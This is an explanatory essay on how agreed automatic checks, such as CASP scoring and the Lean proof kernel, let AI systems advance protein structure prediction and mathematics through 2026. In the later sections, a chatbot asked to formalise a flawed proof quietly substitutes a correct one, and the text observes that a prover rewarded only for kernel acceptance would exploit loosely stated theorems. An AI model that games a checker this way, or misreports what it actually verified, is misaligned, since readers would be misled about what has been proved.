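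Evolutionary data mattered as well, since AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops sharply when the databases hold fewer than about 30 relatives of a protein. But every team in 2020 could use the same archive and sequence databases, and AlphaFold 2's median error was still about a third of the runner-up's. Most of that gap must come from the network's design and DeepMind's engineering, though the company also had more computing power than most university groups. When its researchers removed parts of the network one at a time, most removals reduced accuracy only slightly, so no single invention explains the result.

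CASP's own contribution is harder to measure. It gave DeepMind, an AI company with little history in biology, a well-defined problem, an agreed score and a date. It also made the result believable. DeepMind could have tested AlphaFold on recent structures from the archive, but other scientists would have had to trust that none had leaked into the training data. CASP's blind test removed that concern, and structural biologists accepted the 2020 result almost at once. Nobody knows whether AlphaFold would have arrived much later without the contest, but the slow progress before 2018 shows that a blind contest alone was not enough.

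The contest nearly ended after the US National Institutes of Health did not renew its grant in 2025. Google DeepMind provided interim funding, so the organisers now depend partly on a company whose programs they test.

### Proteins at the limit, RNA far behind

For single proteins, Kryshtafovych and colleagues report a small improvement in scores between 2020 and 2022 and almost none in 2024, although DeepMind had by then released AlphaFold 3. They do not blame the methods, because for most proteins the predictions probably agree with the laboratory measurements as closely as the errors in those measurements allow. Measured structures become less useful for scoring predictions once the predictions are about as accurate, and in 2024 an assessor even used predictions to suggest corrections to three of the measured structures.

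Most of the remaining failures involve large proteins. Of the 21 proteins or parts of proteins on which even the best model scored below 90, only three came from targets with fewer than 500 residues. For much of CASP's history, teams that added human judgement did better than servers, which are programs that run without human help. This time the best-scoring entrant was a server, so automation of this task is close to complete. In August 2026 Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* explains that the system had largely accomplished its task and that researchers elsewhere were already carrying the work forward.

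Many proteins work in groups, and predicting how they fit together is harder. The usual score for these complexes runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model reproduces the contacts between the partners. Scores rose sharply between 2020 and 2022, when teams applied AlphaFold's methods to complexes, and the median of the best models is now around 0.8. The organisers don't know the exact experimental limit, but they think it is higher.

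Predictions are particularly weak for antibodies, the proteins that immune systems make to attach to viruses and other invaders. Models were poor for three of the eight targets in which an antibody or a similar molecule binds to another protein. The organisers think this is because evolutionary evidence is lacking. Two proteins that have worked together for millions of years carry traces of each other in their sequences, but an antibody develops in one animal within weeks, so the database holds no such record of the pair. The contest, the archive and the network were the same as for other complexes, so the poor results suggest that AlphaFold's success depended on this evolutionary evidence. One team did comparatively well by combining AlphaFold with an older method based on physics.

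RNA, like protein, is a chain molecule that can fold into complicated shapes, but it has only four kinds of unit. RNA researchers had run their own blind tests, RNA-Puzzles, for about a decade before CASP added RNA in 2022. CASP had 42 RNA targets in 2024. For those without a template, almost every model was poor, and the best deep-learning methods (those that use large neural networks) did no better than older ones. Programs usually predicted the standard pairs that hold two stretches of RNA together, but not the irregular pairs that shape the rest. One target had six irregular pairs observed in the laboratory, and the closest model contained none of them.

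Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is the shortage of known RNA structures. The Protein Data Bank released only 116 structures made solely of RNA in 2024, compared with many thousands that contain proteins. The comparison between RNA and proteins isn't a clean experiment, since different forces shape RNA and may make its structure harder to predict. Still, it counts against the simple claim that agreeing on a check opens a problem to machines, because RNA had the blind test and the score but lacked a large set of known structures for a network to train on.

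### CASP17 and general-purpose agents

The organisers chose the categories for 2026 with these failures in mind. CASP says the 2024 results may represent a plateau and that the new round aims for breakthroughs where deep learning has not yet succeeded, including antibodies, RNA and drug-like molecules. CASP's undated tally of the targets released for the round lists 35 for RNA and 31 for proteins.

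The conference opened in Rome on 30 November 2026. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects among the structures they produce. The article draws on the supercomputing centre's own account and gives rankings without scores. A team can come first even if accuracy has not improved, so the rankings do not show whether it has risen since 2024.

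*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested whether general-purpose AI agents can predict protein structures without a specialised network. It gave CASP16 targets to 12 coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had a fixed amount of time and could not use other neural networks such as AlphaFold. With access to sequence and structure databases, the best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, had a mean GDT_TS of 56.9. Without them it scored 24.1, not far above a random structure. The agents nearly matched AlphaFold 3 when a target had a close template, but scored less than half as much as AlphaFold 3 when a search found none.

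Zheng concludes that people have badly underestimated coding agents. A mean of 56.9 is impressive for programs not designed to predict protein structures, but the pattern suggests that much of their skill is in finding a known structure and adapting it, as human predictors did in the early rounds. The test also wasn't blind, because CASP16 took place in 2024 and the agents' training data may include some of the answers.

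The models have learned something about proteins. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) showed language models the beginnings of 668 little-studied proteins and asked for the next amino acid. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54 percent of the time, but only 9 percent when Tu shuffled the sequences. Models from OpenAI and Google showed almost no such difference. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang mentions another benchmark on which current models, under the conditions of early CASP rounds, beat the best automatic methods of that time. He attributes their success to recall rather than reasoning.

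The agents in Zheng's study also had to search without knowing the correct structure. They could score their attempts with Rosetta, a long-established protein-modelling program, or with a traditional energy formula. Between two attempts by the same agent, the better one got the better score hardly more often than by chance. An agent that tries many shapes therefore has little to guide it, which is the same difficulty that energy estimates posed before CASP began.

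AlphaFold's confidence estimates are a much better guide. In 2024 one group supplied about 8,040 models for each of many targets, and teams tried to pick the most accurate ones without seeing the measured structure. For single proteins, Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that the models chosen by AlphaFold 2's own estimates typically scored only 0.02 below the best available, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. Those chosen by the best independent methods scored about 0.05 below. The estimates also matter outside the contest. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offers more than 260 million predicted structures, and laboratories have measured only a tiny fraction of those proteins. For the rest, the confidence estimate is usually the only check a user has.

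AI agents can also use the score to improve folding programs, since known structures make it easy to tell whether a change helped. *AgentFold* (2026) describes a system in which agents propose a change to a small folding network, write the code, fix its errors, train the network and score its predictions against measured structures. After about 80 variants, the system's best score was 7.5 percent higher than that of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which proposed changes independently with the same number of evaluations. The search took a lot of computation because each variant had to be trained.

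### What the score leaves out

GDT_TS compares one atom per residue in one predicted shape with the same atom in one measured shape. A prediction can score well and still misplace the side chains, the parts of each amino acid that stick out from the backbone and take part in much of the protein's chemistry. The score also doesn't measure how the chain folds. AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape without simulating the steps that lead to it, so solving the contest problem left the folding process largely unexplained.

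The contest rarely tests small changes to a sequence either. In CASP's posted slides on the 2024 results for single proteins, the assessors call the folding problem "solved" because no team's best model had the wrong fold. They add that current methods are known to be insensitive to mutations and to shortened chains. The abstract of their full report, *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, also lists shape changes when one chain binds to another as a weakness. Insensitivity to mutations is serious for medicine, because a program may predict the healthy shape even when a single mutation stops a protein from folding and causes a disease.

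A protein's correct shape doesn't reveal everything about its function. Drug designers, for example, want to know how tightly a small molecule will bind to a protein. In 2024 CASP teams ranked sets of molecules by binding strength, and the best rankings reached a Kendall's tau of only 0.42, meaning they put about 71 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The rankings did not improve when the organisers then gave the teams the measured structures of the molecules bound to the proteins, so even perfect structure predictions would not have been enough to rank the molecules well.

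Many proteins also switch between shapes as they work, and some have no settled shape. Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe ten targets from 2024 with more than one distinct shape. The assessors counted five partial successes, but a team predicted a previously unknown shape with high accuracy in only one case. Methods that do very well on a protein's usual shape may just be returning the shape most common in the archive.

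Protein movement is hard to score as well as hard to predict. In one 2024 test, teams submitted up to 1,000 shapes for a short, flexible link between two parts of a bacterial protein, and assessors compared them with two kinds of laboratory data. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both, and the ones that fitted one kind best did not rank highly on the other. When a protein had a single stable shape, a mismatch nearly always meant that the model was wrong, but the organisers point out that a predicted shape of a flexible protein may match no measurement and still be real, because no laboratory has observed it yet.

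## How did proof assistants open mathematics to machine search?

A reader can check a mathematical proof from the text alone, without the laboratory results that protein predictors depended on. Until recently, that reader had to be a person, and an expert can spend months on one long proof. A machine that tries millions of proofs needs a checker that takes seconds and never accepts a proof with a gap.

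The principle behind such a checker is about a century old. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls that the mathematician David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements. Each one must be either an axiom of logic or a statement B that follows from two earlier entries, "A" and "A implies B". Anyone could check such a list without understanding it. But even simple theorems need very long lists, and Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has tried to publish one. Proof assistants make the idea practical by filling in most of the small steps.

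### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013, is the proof assistant that most AI researchers now use. A user first writes the theorem as a *statement* in Lean's language. Lean then displays a *proof state*, which lists the facts available so far and the goal still to prove. The user changes the state with commands called *tactics* until no goal remains. This is a complete proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

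```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℕ)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  use k + m
  rw [hk, hm, mul_add]
```

The first three lines are the statement. The symbol ℕ stands for the whole numbers from 0 up, and ∃ means "there is". The label `ha` names the assumption that *a* is twice some number, `hb` names the same assumption about *b*, and the goal is to show that *a* + *b* is twice some number *n*. The other four lines are tactics.

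| Tactic | Effect | Goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha` | Picks a number *k* with *a* = 2*k* and calls that equation `hk` | There is an *n* with *a* + *b* = 2*n* |
| `obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb` | Does the same for *b* and *m* | The same |
| `use k + m` | Offers *k* + *m* as the number *n* | *a* + *b* = 2(*k* + *m*) |
| `rw [hk, hm, mul_add]` | Replaces *a* by 2*k* and *b* by 2*m*, then multiplies out the bracket | None, since both sides are now 2*k* + 2*m* |

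Only `use k + m` takes any thought. If the user had typed `use k`, Lean would have accepted the tactic, but the new goal, *a* + *b* = 2*k*, is usually false, and no later tactic could have proved it. Lean flags other mistakes immediately. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) includes a screenshot of an unfinished proof that no fraction squares to 2, in which Lean has underlined a faulty step in red.

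Each tactic builds part of a fully detailed proof, and a small program called the *kernel* then checks the whole proof against a fixed set of logical rules. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that if the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms, however the proof was found. A tactic can therefore be a buggy program or a language model's guess without putting the result at risk.

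### Why a kernel was not enough

The kernel only passes or fails a finished proof, which is why FunSearch's designers left proofs out. Lean's proof states help somewhat, since a search can drop a tactic as soon as it fails. But the number of goals left is a poor measure of progress, because a good tactic may split one goal into five easy ones and a bad tactic may leave a single false goal. A search program needed a way to judge which states were promising.

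It also needed mathematics to work with. The kernel contains rules of logic but no prime numbers, polynomials or geometry. In 2017 Lean's users began to build a shared library, *mathlib*, which by 2025 held more than 200,000 theorems. The example above uses mathlib's `mul_add`, the rule that *x*(*y* + *z*) = *xy* + *xz*. Without the library's definitions, nobody could state most research problems in Lean. Its proofs also gave AI developers training examples for their models.

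People wrote almost all of this by hand. In 2021 a group of them used Lean to verify a difficult modern theorem by Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician. Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021) called this the first real contribution by a proof assistant to the leading edge of research. Lean checked a proof that Scholze already had, so people still did all the searching for new proofs.

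AI researchers also needed a common set of problems. In 2021 Kunhao Zheng, Jesse Michael Han and Stanislas Polu published miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 formally stated school, university and competition problems, half of them for testing. Any proof the kernel accepts counts, so the benchmark needs no answer key. The best model they tried proved fewer than a third of the test problems. By 2025 the best systems could prove nearly all of them, so miniF2F scores no longer show which of the strong systems is better.

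A newer benchmark on Lean's website, lean-eval, uses hard theorems whose statements need few definitions beyond those in mathlib and which usually have a known proof in ordinary language. An automatic tool called comparator checks each submission. In an early snapshot of the leaderboard, ByteDance's Seed Prover led with 45 problems solved. In a later snapshot, Axiom Math's prover led with 264, although the problem set may have grown in between.

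A few hundred problems are enough for a test but far too few for training. Mathematicians have written millions of problems in ordinary language. Having a model translate them into Lean is called *autoformalization*. Lean rejects a translation that breaks its grammar, but it can't detect a grammatical one that changes the problem's meaning. Such a change matters a great deal when someone wants the answer to the original problem.

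### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined these pieces. Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2025, in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. The system works as follows:

1. A version of Gemini, Google's language model, translates about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem.
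2. A separate neural network learns from text and code, and then from roughly 300,000 steps in mathlib's proofs. Each step pairs a proof state with the tactic that a person used next.
3. To attack a statement, the network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will take. The search program tries the suggestions in Lean and spends most of its time on the states that look closest to a finished proof. DeepMind had used a similar method in AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go.
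4. The system tries to prove or disprove each statement. Whenever it succeeds and Lean confirms the result, the network trains on the steps that worked. It then suggests better tactics, which brings harder statements within reach.
5. For a very hard target, a language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases and generalisations. The system repeats steps 3 and 4 on the variants and the target together.

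Mistranslations do little harm in training, because the network can learn from proving or disproving a statement even if it differs from the original problem.

The estimate in step 3 supplies the partial score that the kernel lacks. AlphaProof subtracts one point for every tactic, so the value of a state is minus the number of tactics still needed. If a tactic splits the goal into two parts that need 3 and 7 more tactics, AlphaProof counts only the longer branch and values the state at −7 instead of −10. This encourages it to break hard goals into easier ones. The network learned to recognise promising states from attempts that had ended in a proof, without hand-written rules, so its graded score was learned from the kernel's pass-or-fail checks.

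The variants in step 5 give the network easier problems to learn from when every attempt at the target fails.

AlphaProof also avoided the data shortage that has held back RNA prediction. It began with a modest number of human proofs and then made its own training data, because the kernel could confirm each new proof.

In July 2024 DeepMind tried AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. People translated the problems into Lean. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. The two it failed to solve were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The contestants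 had nine hours for all six problems, whereas AlphaProof took up to three days on a single problem.

### Proofs in ordinary language

A year later, models from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard within the contest's time limit without using Lean. They wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and people marked them. Olympiad solutions are logical arguments that can run to several pages, and AI systems had failed spectacularly at such problems until that year, according to Scientific American. Google, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, said it trained its model using reinforcement learning with more data on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. The model also had more time to think, a collection of good solutions to earlier problems, and some general hints.

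A model that writes proofs in ordinary language can use any mathematics it has learned, even if mathlib doesn't contain it, and can skip routine steps. But no program can verify with certainty that the result is correct. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten research problems of a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

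One approach is to find the proof in ordinary language and formalize it afterwards. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, describes this process. A model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. Lean therefore confirmed the arguments but did not guide the search for them. The results include new limits on how densely spheres can fill space in high dimensions and a disproof of Connes's longstanding rigidity conjecture about groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The tokens (pieces of text) needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's public prices.

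Other researchers continued to search in Lean itself. *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in which language models propose proof strategies and Lean checks each step. It solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to the abstract of the same work, *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* (2026), a much simpler agent that just alternated between writing proofs and checking them could repeat the Erdős successes, though it cost more on the hardest problems.

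### OpenAI's release of 6 October

Most of the famous results of 2026 came from models that could reason in ordinary language. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, dates the start of these successes to May, when an OpenAI model resolved a fairly well-known conjecture of Erdős about distances between points. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

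On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. It counts 63 percent of the problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it produced a result for roughly one in eleven. Most results came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average effort at about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service at the time.

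Four days later, 42 percent of the results had a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI had promised to add more as it obtained them. More than half of the results therefore cannot have come from a search that stopped when Lean accepted a proof. The model presumably picked them out from thousands of failures by its own judgement, which seems to have been good. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level, though four days gave experts very little time to find mistakes. In notes quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warns that some of the unformalized results could have issues.

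One of the 372 problems was the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns networks in which every point must receive one of a fixed set of colours. Each link has a rule that allows, for any colour at one end, exactly one colour at the other. A program can quickly tell whether some colouring obeys every rule, because the colour of one point determines the colours of all the points connected to it. But Khot conjectured that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always distinguish networks in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from those in which hardly any can.

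The proof has consequences for practical problems such as Max-Cut, where the task is to divide a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A fast method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8 percent of the maximum number of links. OpenAI's model proved that guaranteeing any higher percentage is as hard as finding the exact answer to the hardest problems of this kind.

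OpenAI published a Lean formalization of the Unique Games proof alongside a conventional paper. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and described its central construction as completely new. Aaronson was still fairly sure of the proof because of the Lean certificate. OpenAI has not credited Lean with any part in finding the argument, so Lean's main contribution was probably to let experts trust a proof they did not yet understand.

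The release also included a proof that L = BPL. L is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, which for a trillion-bit input is some fixed multiple of 40 bits. BPL is the class it can solve with the same memory if it may also make random choices and occasionally be wrong. The theorem shows that randomness doesn't let such a computer solve any more problems. Aaronson writes that its truth was never in serious doubt, but a community of researchers had been trying to prove it. His entry on the result mentions no Lean certificate, and only some of the release had one, so it is unclear whether anyone has formalized this proof.

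### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result of the year concerns prime numbers. A formula estimates how many primes there are below any number *n*. If the hypothesis Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 is true, the formula's error is never much larger than the square root of *n*. For example, there are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the error would be around 10¹². Formally, the hypothesis is about the zeta function, which takes complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part) as inputs. Under the hypothesis, every input at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

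In October OpenAI's model proved a weaker version, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. In the same example this would allow an error of around 10²¹. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width. Leech and colleagues note that there is a Lean version whose statement takes only nine lines, because mathlib already contained the zeta function. Anthropic's model, Claude, had earlier proved its own result about the function's zeros. Two Anthropic mathematicians examined that proof while a colleague worked with Claude to formalize it.

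On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. In a note quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he says that he guided the work to the right starting point and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. Maier adds that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, which adapts a method that had already worked on a simpler related problem.

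Alpöge released a Lean library instead of publishing a paper. A draft in ordinary language had run past 250,000 pages, and he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument himself. The library has 17 million lines of code and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written.

A day later, volunteers had checked the proof, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes. The proof used mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already examined carefully. Dozens of people compiled the proof's library without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem matched mathlib's statement exactly. Several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these kernels come with formal proofs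 that they cannot accept a false one. Maier reports that on 22 November some of the slowest runs were still going, but no check had rejected anything.

Alpöge mentions the discovery and the formalization separately, which suggests that the ideas came before the Lean code. How much Lean helped along the way is less clear. Nobody had read the whole argument, so either Claude kept hundreds of thousands of pages consistent by itself or Lean caught mistakes as the proof grew. Either way, mathematicians accepted the result within days only because a machine could check it. They might have needed years to accept a draft of that length without a formal version.

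A Lean certificate has also been a good predictor of whether an AI proof will hold up. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Aaronson (2026) observed in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, whereas several without one had failed. The comparison may slightly overstate Lean's value, since the arguments that models manage to formalize may have been clearer and less error-prone to begin with.

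### Proving that something cannot exist

Two more results followed within four days. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about two ways of combining the entries of a square grid of numbers. Both use every possible selection of entries with exactly one in each row and column, and multiply the entries in each selection together. The "permanent" adds all of these products, while the "determinant" adds half and subtracts the other half. Mathematicians have long had fast methods for computing the determinant. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that, according to the new theorem, the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

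The next day OpenAI released a proof about matrix multiplication, the problem on which AlphaEvolve had improved Strassen's method for 4 × 4 grids. For large *n* × *n* grids, the number of steps grows roughly as *n* to some power. That power is 3 for the method taught in school and about 2.81 for Strassen's. OpenAI's October release included a method with a power of 9/4, or 2.25. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the November proof, which shows that no method can have a lower power.

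AlphaEvolve could not have found this second half. Evolutionary search suited the search for new multiplication methods because a program can test each one by working through the algebra. But a theorem that no better method exists must rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Only a proof can do that, so a machine searching for such a theorem needs a way to check proofs. The laboratories released both November results as written papers, and it is unclear whether either has a Lean version.

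## What does a machine-checked proof leave unchecked?

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. To rely on the result, a reader also needs to know whether that statement says what its author meant and whether the result matters. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, treat validity, meaning and importance as three separate layers of verification. They argue that a machine can check only the first, and that people have to judge the other two.

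The kernel is a program too, so it can contain mistakes. In the summer of 2026, AI agents and other automated tools found several. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) reports that Lean accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and that an independent checker called nanoda missed the error too. Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics, provided set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, and a faulty compiler could still introduce errors, so the developers also wrote a version in another programming language. A false proof would now have to get past several programs that are unlikely to share a bug.

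DeMillo and Lipton also think that users must trust the language model that found the argument, but the kernel's check makes this unnecessary.

### A counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Mathematicians have known since the 1990s that it is true. Yet Lean accepts this short "disproof":

```lean
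theorem fermat_was_wrong :
    ∃ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 ∧ x ^ n + y ^ n = z ^ n :=
  ⟨0, 0, 0, 3, by norm_num⟩
```

The statement is that there are natural numbers *x*, *y*, *z* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, such that *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ*. The last line of the proof sets *x*, *y* and *z* to 0 and *n* to 3, and the tactic `norm_num` does the arithmetic. The proof is correct, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. But ℕ includes 0 in Lean, and the author forgot to require positive numbers. With that requirement added, the statement is false.

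The mathematician Kevin Buzzard deliberately makes the same slip in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), but in the statement of a theorem itself. The missing condition makes that statement false, so any attempted proof will fail and somebody will probably notice. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. A machine rewarded whenever the kernel accepts a proof would immediately find the zeros.

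Experts make subtler mistakes in formal statements. Lean requires every function to return a value for every input, so mathlib's zeta function has a value even at 1, where the true function is infinite. An early formal version of the Riemann hypothesis did not exclude that input. Fukui explains in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) that the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false if the value there had been zero. Two mathematicians proved that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement explicitly excludes 1.

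Kallel and El Louadi give an example from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no packing of equal spheres fills more than π/√18, or about 74 percent, of space. The intended theorem was that the density within a ball of radius *r* is at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*, with one constant *c* for all packings. The project proved a version in which *c* could differ from one packing to another. This version still limits each packing's density as *r* grows, but it is a weaker claim, and no kernel could have detected the difference.

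### How much people still have to read

A reader who wants to know what a theorem means can skip its proof. Kallel and El Louadi measured how much less there is to read for the ten results that OpenAI released with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, so an expert needs to read only about 1/380 of the total.

But the statements of the 38 theorems contain 218 purpose-made definitions. One file, on arranging points on a sphere, has 60 definitions for four theorems. Another, on a problem important to cryptography, has its own definitions of computers and of the class NP. Many experts have already read the definitions in mathlib, but somebody must still compare each of these new ones with its usual meaning. The release's records list the statements as reviewed by an AI agent, though Kallel and El Louadi allow that people may have read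 them too.

One of the ten results led to a dispute. Connes's rigidity conjecture is that certain infinite groups must be the same if particular algebras built from them are the same. A disproof needs two different groups that have the same algebra and meet all the conjecture's conditions. Within a day, a critique claimed that OpenAI's groups failed one of the conditions. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it, and others found an apparent error in the critique, which itself looked machine-written. The dispute was still open on 28 August, four weeks after the release. The Lean statement is only 223 lines long, but Kallel and El Louadi found no public sign that a qualified specialist had read it and explained what it means.

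They take this as evidence that a Lean certificate can fail to settle an argument. It can, but the critique seems weak. By their own account, the Lean statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel has confirmed that the groups in the Lean file satisfy that condition, and the critique could apply only to the groups as the paper describes them. An expert would do better to examine the other definitions. One of them may test a property of the groups on a narrower range of cases than usual, though Kallel and El Louadi list this as something to check rather than as an error.

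Buzzard's post on Xena gives larger examples. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium problems, would currently need over 10,000 lines of new code for definitions that mathlib lacks. Axiom Math recently formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked the hardest ones carefully. He considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense, because a wrong definition of one group would probably have left the real group off the list, making the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

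The Lean code released with a paper sometimes proves something other than the paper's main theorem. OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 papers, and for about 38 of them the code does not even state the main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of an algebra conjecture that has been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think the proof of the conjecture had been machine-checked.

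### Can a program compare the meanings?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can confirm without human help that a formal statement matches an informal question. To compare the two, the program would first need a formal version of the question, and somebody would then have to check that version against the original. This repeats until a person judges that some formal statement means what was intended. The tool *LeanTrail* also relies on judgement to match the theorems in a paper to those in its Lean code. As *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) explains, Lean checks the proofs, but a language model judges the match.

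The argument shows that a person must judge at some point, but experts can examine a definition once and any number of theorems can then use it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that mathlib now has more than 100,000 definitions. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis benefited from this kind of reuse because it used mathlib's own statement. Fukui calls the people who had written and checked that statement the proof's effective referees.

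Mathematicians can also test a definition by deriving known facts from it. After the release, Andrew Sutherland used separately formalized theorems to connect the result to whole-number inequalities that don't involve the zeta function's zeros. A badly wrong definition would probably have prevented this.

Fukui would like a public registry of open problems with agreed formal statements, and a project called Formal Conjectures already collects them. A registry suits famous problems that existing libraries can express. Fukui admits that it doesn't suit most mathematics, because authors usually settle on the exact statement while they work on the proof.

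### The Navier–Stokes proof in Lean and in prose

A Lean certificate also proves less about the accompanying paper than readers may assume. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that a smooth flow under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down after a finite time. It released the proof as a paper and as Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the two differ, and that Lean therefore does not guarantee that the paper's argument is correct.

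In one example, a chatbot was given a wrong proof of an easy theorem: *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When asked to write the same argument in Lean, the chatbot returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted it, but the original argument was still wrong. A system that has to keep revising a translation until Lean accepts it is likely to make this kind of correction, since replacing a faulty step is the quickest way to succeed.

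In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds a function's first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs *m* + 5 derivatives to reach the same conclusion, so it is weaker. The Lean code's bound on the effect of pressure also differs from the paper's and comes from a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the paper contains an error. The weaker estimate in the Lean code was enough to prove the theorem. But a mathematician who used the paper's stronger estimate for another problem would be relying on a result that Lean had not checked. This limitation matters because mathematicians often reuse the steps of a proof as well as its conclusion.

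The same paper argues that translating mathematics faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can solve that problem in every case. But such results concern the worst cases, so a program could still translate ordinary papers well. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) describes a system that translates proofs from Euclid's *Elements* into Lean and tests whether each translation follows the original argument. The system has found real errors in arguments written by people and by AI. Its five tests can expose an unfaithful translation, but passing them doesn't guarantee that a translation is faithful, so a person or a language model still has to make the final judgement.

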